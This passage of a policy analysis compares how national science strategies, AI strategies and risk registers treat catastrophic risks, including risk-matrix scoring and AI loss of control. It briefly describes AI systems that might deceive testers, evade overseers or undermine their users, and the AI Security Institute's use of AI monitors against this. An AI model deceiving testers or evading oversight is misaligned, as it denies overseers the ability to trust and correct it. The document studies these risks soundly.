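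Because a challenge has no threshold, officials can add and remove entries without explaining why. *The second Horizon Europe strategic plan 2025-2027*, the European Commission's web page about the same EU plan, gives climate change, biodiversity, the digital transition and ageing as examples, but omits health threats and pollution, which are on the longer list. The Commission was surely shortening the list for a web page and had not decided that epidemics no longer mattered. But if an official removed a pandemic from a scored register, colleagues could ask what had happened to its score.

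A politician can make problems sound more serious without saying how serious any one of them is. In *New research and innovation strategy can shape Ireland's future*, a newspaper article about the Irish strategy, Harris gave climate, housing and health as examples of complex problems and said that "some of these challenges are existential". He did not say which ones, and a housing shortage is not considered a threat to humanity's survival.

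This looseness is useful because a strategy built on challenges can cover slow problems, such as climate change and the loss of species, that do not fit a list of sudden emergencies. It can also, in principle, cover a danger that has never occurred and whose probability nobody can estimate, because its writers only have to convince colleagues that the danger deserves study. A risk assessor would have to find a number for such a danger or leave it out.

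### Missions

Governments often turn a challenge into a mission, a narrower and checkable goal. Nesta Challenges, a British organisation that runs innovation prizes, welcomed the "specific, measurable and timed" missions promised in the 2021 innovation strategy. Its paper *Mission Possible* (2021) gives two main reasons. Missions tie public investment more directly to the social and economic goals that matter most to the public, and they help the many organisations involved work in the same direction. Companies may also invest more readily if they can predict what the government will do.

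"Tackle climate change" is therefore a challenge, while "make this region's buses emission-free by 2035" would be a mission. Missions are specific partly so that people can see if they fail.

Ireland's Department of Further and Higher Education, Research, Innovation and Science describes its version as a way to fund research by outcome. Researchers from different disciplines work with the people who will use the results, and the funder accepts that some projects will fail. The department drew the idea partly from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Irish funders ran a joint emergency call for proposals and behavioural scientists worked alongside virologists and vaccine developers. It wanted to keep that kind of collaboration for "future external global shocks".

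Ireland gained a method of funding from its experience of the pandemic and applied it first to less sudden problems. Its National Grand Challenges Programme received €71 million from the EU's pandemic recovery fund to support the green transition and digital transformation, and the first calls for projects, in the summer of 2022, were for those two subjects. The department also mentioned health and agriculture as areas for the programme, so a project on infectious disease was possible.

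American missions, by contrast, start from technologies, and the public problem that each might solve comes second or does not come up. Kratsios and Vought want Americans back on the Moon by 2028, commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s, and a doubling of the productivity of American research within a decade with the help of AI. These goals have deadlines and are at least as specific as anything in the Irish strategy. Kratsios and Vought take the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as their models. The Manhattan Project produced the first nuclear weapons, and so helped to create one of the dangers that researchers on catastrophic risk study, but the memorandum cites it only as an example of what concentrated effort can achieve.

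The British government's "national missions" are closer to what other governments would call challenges. It therefore helps to check whether a strategy's missions start with a problem to solve or a technology to build.

A mission can address rare disasters. A government could promise to have a working vaccine within a set number of days of identifying any new virus, or to find nearly all the asteroids above a certain size by a certain year. Either goal would be specific, measurable and timed, because it concerns what people can do in advance, whether or not the disaster happens.

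### Why familiar problems get in

The Australian and American governments started from different questions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked which problems the country faced, and its list included pandemics and climate change. Kratsios and Vought asked how the United States could keep its lead in science and in the technologies built on it. Their list included neither danger, as would be expected of a list of technologies.

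The Australian selection is the more informative of the two because the government was looking for problems and could have included a rare, extreme one. It mostly chose problems that Australians were familiar with. COVID-19 had closed the country's borders, bushfires and floods had destroyed homes within the previous five years, and disinformation and cyberattacks were in the news. The selection does not name dangers with no recent example, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

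Part of the explanation is how the department gathered ideas. It received 313 written submissions in the first phase of a national consultation and more than 170 in the second. Australia's chief scientist held more than 30 roundtables, and 23 workshops helped to refine the drafts. Participants spent over 1,300 hours in the workshops and meetings. This gave the priorities more legitimacy than a few officials could have given them alone, but people who answer a consultation tend to write about the problems they work on or live with. The department quotes energy researchers on energy, ecologists on ecosystems, and marine scientists on biodiversity. A danger that few people study and nobody has experienced will have few advocates in such a process, however many people it might kill.

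Ireland also consulted the public through its *Creating Our Future* campaign, which drew more than 18,000 submissions. An independent expert group sorted them into 16 themes, including an inclusive society, housing and national resilience. The resilience theme could include preparation for an extreme disaster, but it is so broad that it could just as easily lead only to research on flood barriers.

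Australia's timetable also suits some problems much better than others. Its outcomes have a ten-year horizon, and the department reviews the priorities every five years, partly to monitor progress. Suppose a continuing problem kills 1,000 people every year, while a disaster has a 1% chance per decade of killing a million. Over the long run, both cause an average of 10,000 deaths a decade. A minister who funds research on the continuing problem may be able to point to lives saved at the next review, but in 99 decades out of 100 there will be no disaster to test the other research against.

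A long list of equal items hides differences in scale. The Australian health priority lists pandemics between the social and environmental causes of ill health and healthcare literacy, meaning how well people understand medical information. All three deserve research, but the layout doesn't show that only pandemics could kill millions of people within a year.

The Australian approach does include some extreme dangers. It covers severe pandemics, which are as extreme as almost anything on the usual lists of global catastrophes, and climate tipping points, which scientists know largely from models and from the distant past. Familiarity seems to explain the selection better than mildness does. People had lived through a pandemic, and climate change was already a priority to which tipping points could be added.

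A further exception is "rapid technology changes", which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists among the causes of shocks for which the country should be ready. The department was therefore willing to name a source of trouble that had not yet taken a definite form, though the phrase is vague enough to cover anything from sudden unemployment to something much worse. Ireland's department similarly allowed for emerging problems by planning an advisory forum that could use foresight exercises, which are structured attempts to imagine possible futures, to find new subjects that might merit national priority. Such exercises are a more promising way to identify an unfamiliar danger than a public consultation, because they do not depend on the public having already encountered the problem.

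In the EU, spending targets can reinforce the preference for familiar problems. The European Commission commits at least 35% of its research programme's money to climate action, 10% of the 2025–2027 budget to biodiversity, and at least €13 billion over seven years to core digital technologies. "Reducing losses from natural, accidental and human-made disasters" is one of 32 expected impacts, alongside others on crime, cybersecurity and rural development. The wording is broad enough to include the worst disasters imaginable, but a funder could meet the goal entirely through better flood warnings and fire safety, where most applicants probably have expertise.

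### How far three texts can be generalised

Among the three complete texts, Australia's strategy promises research on pandemics and tipping points, so general science strategies do not all ignore catastrophic dangers. They also do not all use pandemics and climate change to justify their budgets, since the American memorandum cites neither.

Three documents are too few to establish that the words "catastrophic" and "existential" are rare in national strategies. If half of all such strategies contained at least one of the two words, a random sample of three would still include none of those strategies one time in eight. This sample is also not random, since Australia, Britain and the United States are rich, English-speaking allies whose officials read one another's documents. Some of the contrast between the three texts comes from their being different kinds of document. There is less reason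 for budget guidance to agencies to describe the country's problems than for a statement written after a national consultation to do so.

Timing also complicates the comparison. The Australian priorities date from August 2024, before the present American administration took office, and the American memorandum came almost two years later. Their differences could reflect national habits, a change of political mood across several countries, or the preferences of the people in charge. Comparing successive editions from the same country would help separate these explanations, but the British case suggests that this is hard even within one country, because the kind of document changed along with the government.

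The comparison leaves out Japan, China and the EU's next research programme, any of which could change it. Japan's cabinet approved a new five-year science plan in the spring of 2026. *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2026) summarises the plan under three pillars: reviving basic science, concentrating on strategic technologies, and linking science more closely to national security. The government's investment target is 60 trillion yen over five years. According to *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026), Prime Minister Takaichi called the plan a way to make science "a growth driver" and to build a stronger and more prosperous Japan.

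The summary of Japan's plan and the speech about it sound more like the American strategy than the Australian one, but they are poor guides to what the plan contains. Kwarteng's opening remarks on the British innovation strategy of 2021 suggested a document about climate change and pandemics, but the strategy's primary objective was private investment. Japan's plan could instead cover more dangers than its publicity suggests, because ministers prefer to promote it as a plan for growth even if it includes research on earthquakes or epidemics.

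## How the strategies treat advanced AI

General science strategies mostly treat AI as a critical technology, important to the economy or to security. Officials then try to help domestic companies and universities build it, to persuade businesses and public services to adopt it, and to secure it.

In technology policy, "secure" usually means that rivals cannot steal designs and that unfriendly countries cannot cut off supplies of chips or software, but it can also mean that people are protected from the technology itself. A government can guard its AI companies against spies without assessing whether their products are dangerous.

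None of the general strategies from Britain, the United States and Australia describes a harm that advanced AI might cause. The British framework treats AI as a source of products to bring to market "quickly and safely", and the American priorities for 2028 make AI a national mission. Australia's phrase "rapid technology changes" comes closest to a warning, but it could equally refer to robots or gene editing.

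Some governments also publish separate lists of critical technologies. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, August 2026) describes a White House list of 15 technologies that matter for national security. The list leaves out open-weight AI, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models particularly concern people who worry about misuse, because developers cannot recall them after release or stop users from removing their safeguards. But officials choose the entries for their importance to the country, so the list doesn't show whether the White House considers open-weight models dangerous.

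The Biden administration's 2024 list included technologies for improving AI safety among its subfields of AI, but it is still a list of things to develop and does not describe what might go wrong.

### What four AI strategies name

Specialised AI strategies have more room to discuss dangers. Since the start of 2025, the Government of Canada has issued *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), the Australian Government its *National AI Plan* (2025), the UK Government its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and the Trump Administration *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025).

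| Strategy | Severe harms named | Loss of control | Research or institution in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, June 2026 | Cyber and national security threats from advanced AI; interference in elections | Not named | C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute; support for research on safe AI models |
| Australia, December 2025 | "New and unknown threats"; artificial general intelligence as a possible threat | Not named in the chapter on safety | A new AI Safety Institute |
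| UK, January 2025 | "The most significant risks", unspecified | Not named in the section on safety and regulation | Growth of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute); more grants for safety research |
| US, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Not among the risks listed for the most powerful models | A military research programme on understanding and controlling AI; government testing of models |

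The Trump administration is the most specific about misuse. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development, and it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to work with developers to test leading models for these risks. To address biological risks, it would also require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen both the genetic sequence and the customer. The administration wants a way to enforce this because until now it has relied on institutions to say whether they comply. If agencies carry this out, the rule will apply even to biology laboratories that never use AI.

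The plan does not list loss of control as a risk, but it calls for much of the research that someone worried about loss of control would want. It says that the inner workings of leading AI systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It therefore proposes a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research. The programme would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), systems for controlling AI, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The plan sets no budget for it.

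The administration's reason is that armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. Much of the research would be the same whatever the reason, but the reason may affect which problems researchers study first. A programme to produce dependable military systems might study models that misidentify targets before it studies models that deceive their testers.

Searching the American plan for "AI safety" would miss its material on safety, just as searching the British risk register for "existential" misses the pandemic. The law firm Steptoe points out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan. The administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because it disliked the term. But the plan mentions monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and its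 sections on interpretability and control are about safety.

The Australian Government is vaguer about what might happen but looks further ahead. It expects AI to worsen existing national security risks and create unknown ones, and says that its security agencies work with foreign partners on emerging threats. Its example is "the future prospect of AI systems achieving Artificial General Intelligence", which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The plan does not explain why this would be a threat. The concern may be that a hostile state gets such a system first, that a system escapes human control, or both.

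Australia's practical arrangements concern misuse and emergencies. Its home affairs department coordinates a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. The existing national crisis framework would guide the response to a major AI incident, and the government promises to consider how AI harms fit into it. According to The Nightly's *Government plan raises fears AI will exacerbate national security challenges*, the industry and innovation minister, Tim Ayres, said the plan aims to capture the economic opportunities of AI, share the benefits, and keep Australians safe.

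Britain's plan is the least specific about dangers. Its author, the technology investor Matt Clifford, wants the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. He writes that the government must protect people from "the most significant risks presented by AI", but does not identify any. He judges that the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite".

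*Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this a significant shift because safety and security, which were priorities under the previous government, no longer featured prominently. That fairly describes the plan's emphasis, but Clifford also recommends that the government expand the AI Safety Institute's research and quickly settle how it will regulate the most advanced models. He also argues that a country with leading AI companies would have some influence over the "values, safety and governance" of later systems. It is much less certain that a British company could ever be large enough to provide that influence.

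The British plan is vague even though the government knows about the problem. In December 2025 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that it deserved close attention, according to the House of Lords Library. At the first AI safety summit in November 2023, all four governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Australia's plan cites the declaration as proof of the country's commitment to safety but does not repeat that warning.

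Two of the strategies partly guard against the passive route to loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer supervise them. Canada promises to keep a human "in the loop" for meaningful decisions in public services. Australia wants a legal framework that keeps human decision makers accountable for key decisions they make with AI tools. These rules would help only if officials had the time and knowledge to question an AI tool's output. They also apply to government, while most of the handover may happen in businesses. Canada wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034.

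### Newer American measures

No new strategy has replaced the American plan. The government's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* still presents it as current policy and describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It also lists later executive orders, including a June 2026 order on advanced AI innovation and security.

The administration asks companies to let it see powerful new models before they release them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. This request probably comes from that June order. In August, officials finished a voluntary framework for testing the models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the White House had not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests check for signs that a model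 might evade its overseers, or only whether it could help with cyberattacks and weapons.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "the era of super intelligence". The new name does not indicate more concern about superhuman systems. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled an accord with AI companies the same day, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. A report described in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) found that the government increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control powerful AI.

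A public research plan would make the government less dependent on them. In its 2025 strategy the Trump administration promised to make interpretability, control and robustness priorities in a forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. The White House science office asked for advice on what that document should contain. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned that as AI systems become more autonomous they "may become deceptive or even misaligned". It suggested four goals:

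- better tests of models' security, reliability and abilities
- more secure AI supply chains and infrastructure
- ways to monitor what adversaries' AI can do
- research on systems in which many AI agents interact

The science office almost certainly recognized the danger after reading that. But in August 2026 Stan reported that the office still had to produce an AI plan, apparently this one. If so, the administration had gone more than a year without publishing the document in which it meant to rank research on controlling AI against everything else.

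### Canada's strategy and its critics

Canada's strategy is the newest of the four and has drawn the sharpest criticism for its omissions. The government imagines a country in which AI is "not a threat, but a critical piece of technology", but also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The strategy treats this as a problem of low trust and poor knowledge, which hold back AI use, and does not consider whether they might be right.

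In August 2026 the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network, asked four experts what the government should consider about AI and security, and published their replies in *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026). One expert, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, called the strategy "a competent document about a narrow problem". Devlen argued that it considers exposure only in data centres and supply chains, and protects people only from privacy violations and online harms.

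Devlen's main objection was that the strategy misses dangers that may be irreversible. Drawing on work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, he named loss of control over AI, an extreme concentration of power in whoever first controls the most capable systems, and a war between great powers set off by the race to build them. He added catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. He thought a better strategy would have named all four as Canadian security interests and given someone a mandate and a budget to deal with them.

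The government promises to keep reviewing the strategy as AI changes so that it can correct its mistakes. Regular review is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm, because the evidence that the policy was wrong would arrive too late. It works well for problems such as a subsidy that too few companies take up, which officials can redesign the following year.

Devlen also argues that Canada should plan for artificial general intelligence even if it does not build it, because a country that will have to live with systems built elsewhere has strong reason to influence the rules while it can. He is less convincing when he says that loss of control, unlike the other dangers, requires AI that surpasses human intelligence. That may be true of a system that outwits its overseers, but people could also gradually give up control to systems that are merely fast and convenient.

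Matthew da Mota of the Canadian Shield Institute criticised the strategy on different grounds, arguing that the government treats sovereignty as an industrial question of chips, models and data centres, and so "mistakes ownership for control". In his view, sovereignty depends more on whether Canadians can still check what they know. A ministry could run an AI system in a Canadian data centre and still lose the staff who can tell when it is wrong, and more domestic computing power would not help with that.

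The other two contributors, Jennifer Irish and Dave McMahon, were less critical. They thought the strategy was a good foundation and wanted the government to add investment in security, intelligence and defences against disinformation. These two security specialists did not mention loss of control, which is also absent from official documents.

The government has a reasonable reply. Protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars, and the government calls trust its "north star", arguing that people will not adopt technology they think is dangerous. It promises to expand the safety institute and to support research on Canadian AI models with safety "at their core". It also highlights LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is developing AI to oversee the autonomous systems that leading companies deploy, which is research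 on loss of control, although the strategy does not use that term. The government says LawZero's mission will help keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests".

In the strategy, the government commits to working with leading AI companies and foreign partners against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems", so the forum's editors were also too harsh when they said the strategy did not address security. But this is one action in a very long list, and the strategy does not describe the threats.

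The funding gives some idea of the government's priorities. The safety institute gets C$50 million in new money, the same as a programme to help artists and other creators use AI. That is a tenth of a new fund to help technology companies grow, and a fourteenth of the additional money for smaller companies' computing. Safety research can be cheap compared with data centres, so a smaller budget does not prove neglect. But the strategy names LawZero without allocating it a specific sum, and the first of its new AI missions is in health care, with more to follow in other priority sectors. Devlen is right that the strategy gives nobody the job of dealing with irreversible risks, although some of the relevant research is under way, as the government says.

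### The safety institutes as research policy

AI safety and security institutes, which many governments have set up since 2023, carry out or fund much of that research. They also test advanced models. Their programmes are therefore a better guide to what governments study than the strategies are.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the clearest remit on loss of control. The previous government gave its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million, then launched the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The current government renamed it in 2025 to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. According to the House of Lords Library, two of its teams work directly on loss of control.

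The control team assumes that an AI system might try to undermine the people using it, and looks for ways to stop it from succeeding. In one approach, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious behaviour for a person to examine. This depends on the monitor flagging the right behaviour and raising few enough alarms for people to check.

The alignment team tries to prevent the problem at its source by funding research on training methods that reward the behaviour people intended. A major difficulty is that methods requiring a human expert for each judgement about good behaviour become impractical as systems grow faster and more numerous. The team therefore looks for methods that need little or no human oversight.

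The Canadian AI Safety Institute is smaller and spreads its work more widely. The government set it up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, about C$10 million a year, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The 2026 strategy's C$50 million would double the total if all of it is new. The institute is part of the department responsible for innovation and science. It funds research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gives grants for projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council, which runs projects that the government chooses.

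Some of this work is relevant to loss of control. The council has started 13 projects, on topics that include the risks of autonomous AI agents, and some of the ten grants announced in June 2025 are for AI models that match human values. Canada also agreed a C$1 million partnership with the British institute to fund alignment research. But the two larger research networks announced in November 2025 deal with fake evidence in courts and with AI that handles minority dialects badly, which are worthwhile subjects but have little to do with catastrophe.

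The same briefing note, which officials wrote to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, also summarizes the Bletchley Declaration. The summary mentions disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, all forms of misuse, but omits the declaration's warning that AI systems could slip out of human control. A minister who relied on the note could describe the institute's purpose accurately in most respects without learning that Canada had signed a statement containing that warning.

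Australia's institute is the newest. The government pledged A$29.9 million to establish it in 2026, according to SBS's *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. The government divides the institute's work into "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and training, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses the model. A tendency to deceive testers would be an upstream risk, so the remit is wide enough to include loss of control. Much of the institute's job, though, is to advise ministers and regulators on applying existing law.

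### Absent from research policy, or in other documents

Governments address the dangers of AI in research policy, but mostly outside their general science strategies. Misuse appears in the AI strategies, with the most detail in the American one. Research on loss of control takes place mainly in the institutes' programmes and in projects such as the one planned for DARPA, often under headings such as "alignment", "control" or "trust". In Britain, officials who coordinate work on AI risks also keep a departmental register of those risks.

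This arrangement makes sense because testing an advanced model takes specialised staff and the cooperation of the company that built it, and a general research funder would struggle to arrange either. A specialist institute can also change its priorities within months, while Australia reviews its science priorities only every five years.

The disadvantage is that a few small bodies carry most of the responsibility. A university that reads the British framework for the government's priorities will learn only that AI is a technology to develop. Ministers could close or redirect the AI Security Institute without changing that framework. The government said in January 2025 that it intended to put the institute on a legal footing, which would make closing it harder. The Canadian institute's original five years of funding will run out in about 2029, and Canada's AI strategy does not specify which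 department would continue research on loss of control if the government did not renew that funding.

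## How governments rank risks and what the method leaves out

Emergency planners have to assign numbers to the dangers they list, unlike the ministers who write science strategies. The planners' rules for choosing and combining those numbers largely determine which dangers rank near the top, and also keep some off the list entirely.

### The British method, step by step

In Britain, experts inside or outside government first propose a risk. For the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office admitted only risks that would substantially affect safety, security or critical systems "at a national level". Each risk then needs an owner, such as the health department for a pandemic, which would also lead the response.

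The risk owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. Under older instructions, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, the owner describes a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event, based on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Every owner must use the same kind of scenario, because comparing one department's worst case with another's best case would be useless. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, officials assume that half of people fall ill, but accept that the share could be higher or lower. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which published its own assessment of health risks in June 2026, says that such scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

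The demand for evidence favours dangers that have occurred before. An official describing a flood can draw on decades of river records, but has to rely on models and expert opinion to describe something that has never happened.

Next comes likelihood. In *Risk assessments*, the Cabinet Office defines it as the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts. Officials already looked five years ahead in the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* of 2015. They later cut the period to two years and, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, returned to five in the 2023 edition, for non-malicious risks only. Officials convert the percentage into a score from 1 to 5:

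| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario occurring in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Each boundary is five times the one before it. The lowest band has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-thousand event gets the same score as a one-in-a-billion event.

Officials also score impact from 1 to 5, based mainly on the most severe effects across the seven dimensions of harm. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessment, partly to guard against groupthink. Finally, officials plot the risk on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood against impact.

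### What the 2026 matrix contains

The 2026 register contains 95 risks, including the linked scenarios. A pandemic and a failure of the water supply are both in one of the worst squares, each with a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a catastrophic impact. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for people who keep organisations running in emergencies, describes these two as the most severe risks now facing the country.

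Only six risks on the matrix have the top impact score. One is a national power outage, which the UK government considers "highly unlikely", so a risk does not have to be probable to be included. That is an improvement on 2015, when the government looked for events that were "reasonably likely to happen".

Several of the changes in 2026 came from recent events. Officials added "digital resilience failure" to the list after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, added a cyberattack on water infrastructure after reports of real attacks, and revised the power outage entry after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from past disasters is sensible, but a government that mostly updates its list this way will be slow to add dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

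### Two invented scenarios

Suppose a disease (scenario A) has a 15% chance of killing 200,000 people in Britain within five years, and a far worse event (scenario B) has a 0.1% chance of killing half the population of about 69 million in the same period. Multiplying each scenario's chance by its number of deaths gives the expected deaths, meaning the average toll if the same five years were repeated many times.

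| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in five years | 15% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 200,000 | 34.5 million |
| Expected deaths | 30,000 | 34,500 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Chance in 50 years | About 80% | About 1% |

Risk B has slightly more expected deaths than risk A, but it ranks well below A on the matrix because both receive the top impact score and A is much more likely.

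This happens because the impact scale stops too low to distinguish A from B. In the 2025 edition, each step up the scale of deaths was about five times the size of the last, until the open-ended top category. If the scale had continued at that rate, A's 200,000 deaths would score 8 and B's 34.5 million would score 11. B would then gain three points over A for impact, matching the three it loses for likelihood.

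A longer horizon makes B harder to dismiss. B has a 0.1% chance of happening in any five-year period, but about a 1% chance of happening within 50 years if the risk stays constant. Many people alive today will live that long. But A also becomes more likely over 50 years. Both scenarios would rise by one likelihood score, so B would still rank three columns behind A. Extending the horizon would make more difference for a growing danger, since an assessment that covers only the next five years could miss the period when the danger is greatest.

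B might never reach the matrix. The official responsible for pandemics has to exclude highly unlikely extremes, and could reasonably count B as one and choose A as the scenario. The register would then contain a single pandemic with A's numbers and omit more than half of the expected deaths from the two scenarios.

However, a good argument against ranking by expected deaths is that the ranking may look more precise than it is. B ranks above A only if its probability is above about 0.087%. At 0.05%, B's expected deaths would be 17,250, well below A's, and nobody can reliably tell 0.05% from 0.1% for an event without precedent.

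### Boyd and Wilson's critique

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson published a general critique of national risk assessments in the journal *Risk Analysis* in March 2023. They argue that these assessments leave out nearly all the largest risks and rest on assumptions that governments rarely explain.

To show how much assumptions matter, researchers invented six risks with different probabilities and death tolls, then ranked them under different assumptions. They varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (zero or 3%) and the rule for turning the numbers into a ranking. A discount rate gives future harm less weight, so at 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as a death today. The order changed in seven of the eight analyses. A government that publishes only its final ranking therefore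 hides assumptions that can change the order.

Boyd and Wilson also object to the matrix. Three of their six risks ended up close together in its most serious corner, although one of the three had 20 times the expected deaths of another. In the British matrix, a risk with a 5% chance of killing 201 people would get the same scores for likelihood and deaths as one with a 25% chance of killing 1,000, even though the expected toll is about 10 for the first and 250 for the second. Boyd and Wilson would replace the matrix with a list in order of expected harm, once the public and a wide range of experts had debated the assumptions behind it.

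Boyd and Wilson base their criticism of what is missing on five national assessments. None seemed to include many global catastrophic or existential risks, if any. In Norway's assessment, officials noted in a single sentence that a large volcanic eruption could "cool the earth by several degrees", but they did not consider how that would affect the rest of the world. Boyd and Wilson suggest that such an eruption could be the worst event mentioned in any national assessment.

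Boyd and Wilson find that several existential risks have higher expected death tolls than anything normally on governments' risk lists, even over a single year and counting only people alive now. They therefore reject the common assumption that only someone who cares a great deal about distant generations would give priority to these risks. For example, if the annual chance of human extinction from some cause were one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the expected deaths in Britain alone would be 6,900 a year.

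That conclusion depends on the probability. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by economists in Taiwan, cites estimates of about one in 100 million a year for an asteroid or comet impact that ends humanity. That is less than one expected death a year in Britain, fewer than many ordinary accidents cause. Ranking by expected deaths would therefore not put every existential risk at the top. It favours human-made risks, whose probabilities researchers have to estimate from expert opinion, models and strong assumptions because there are no long-run frequencies.

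The same paper cites a study by Graham and colleagues that estimates Australia's losses at about US$4.45 billion from pandemic risk and US$3.58 billion from nuclear war risk. If those figures are even roughly right, a government has nearly as strong an economic reason to assess nuclear war as it has to plan carefully for pandemics.

Some British officials seem to share part of the concern. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a parliamentary committee, Sam Hilton drew on interviews with 12 civil servants and on the country's preparation for COVID-19. He concluded that the classified assessment behind the register does not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate or risks that are improbable but very severe. Twelve interviews are a small sample, but civil servants know more than outsiders about how officials handle the assessment.

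### Kohler's comparison and the European guidance

Kevin Kohler compared nine national assessments in *National Risk Assessments of Cross-Border Risks*, a February 2023 report that Boyd and Wilson summarise. He too found few global catastrophes in them. COVID-19 had exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most of the nine, although it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched its toll, and even those would have placed a much deadlier disease in the same category as COVID-19. Boyd and Wilson ran a workshop that applied the Swiss method to a nuclear winter in a country outside the war, and found the method's upper categories "seriously inadequate".

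Kohler also found that official probabilities can be unstable. In 2015 Swiss officials gave a severe solar storm a one in 80 chance each year, and in 2020 they revised this to one in 1,700. On the British scale, the change would have lowered the storm's likelihood score from 4 to 2. Boyd and Wilson use the example to answer the objection that existential risks are too uncertain to assess. Governments already publish figures that can change twentyfold in five years, so uncertainty alone is a weak reason to exclude a risk. But astronomers can collect more data on solar storms, which may show which figure was closer. Estimates for a war or a technology with no comparable history are much harder to check.

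Volcanoes are an easier case because geologists can estimate how often they erupt. Boyd and Wilson estimate a one in 625 chance each year of an eruption somewhere in the world on the scale of Tambora in 1815, which damaged harvests far from Indonesia. That is about 0.8% over five years and nearly 8% over 50, well within the British likelihood bands, and the evidence is much better than for most global catastrophes. But according to Boyd and Wilson, neither the Swiss nor the British assessment mentions an eruption of this size, although both cover eruptions closer to home. Unlike the invented scenario B, it is neither extremely improbable nor impossible to estimate. Officials probably left it out because they thought about volcanoes mainly in terms of local ash and gas, and did not consider a failed harvest on the other side of the world.

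According to Kohler, the European Commission advises governments to include in their national assessments any risk whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, however rare it is, and ideally to look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. For an economy of about £3 trillion a year, roughly the size of Britain's, the threshold would be £18 billion, which any global catastrophe that reached the country would exceed.

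Boyd and Wilson conclude that the guidance requires governments to assess all global catastrophic and existential risks. That is a fair reading of the threshold, but the guidance is a recommendation, and Britain has left the EU. Kohler's comparison suggests that governments do not follow it closely. Even with the threshold, officials still need evidence that an event is possible and have to describe its effects.

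### The planners' reply

Britain's 2023 risk register is meant to cover a representative range of risks, not every risk, so that people can plan for the consequences many emergencies share, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The government also keeps stockpiles and response teams to deal with these shared consequences, and they could save lives in a disaster that nobody thought to list.

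Scenarios also have to be usable. In England, emergency services, councils and health bodies do much of the detailed planning together in 38 local resilience forums. Cumbria's priorities include fuel deliveries to remote communities, and Norfolk's include storm surges on a low-lying coast. Neither forum would have an obvious use for a scenario in which half the country dies. A plan for it might need measures so expensive that ministers would never approve them, or so drastic that local officials would stop taking the register seriously. The UK government excludes extremes to keep preparations "proportionate and effective".

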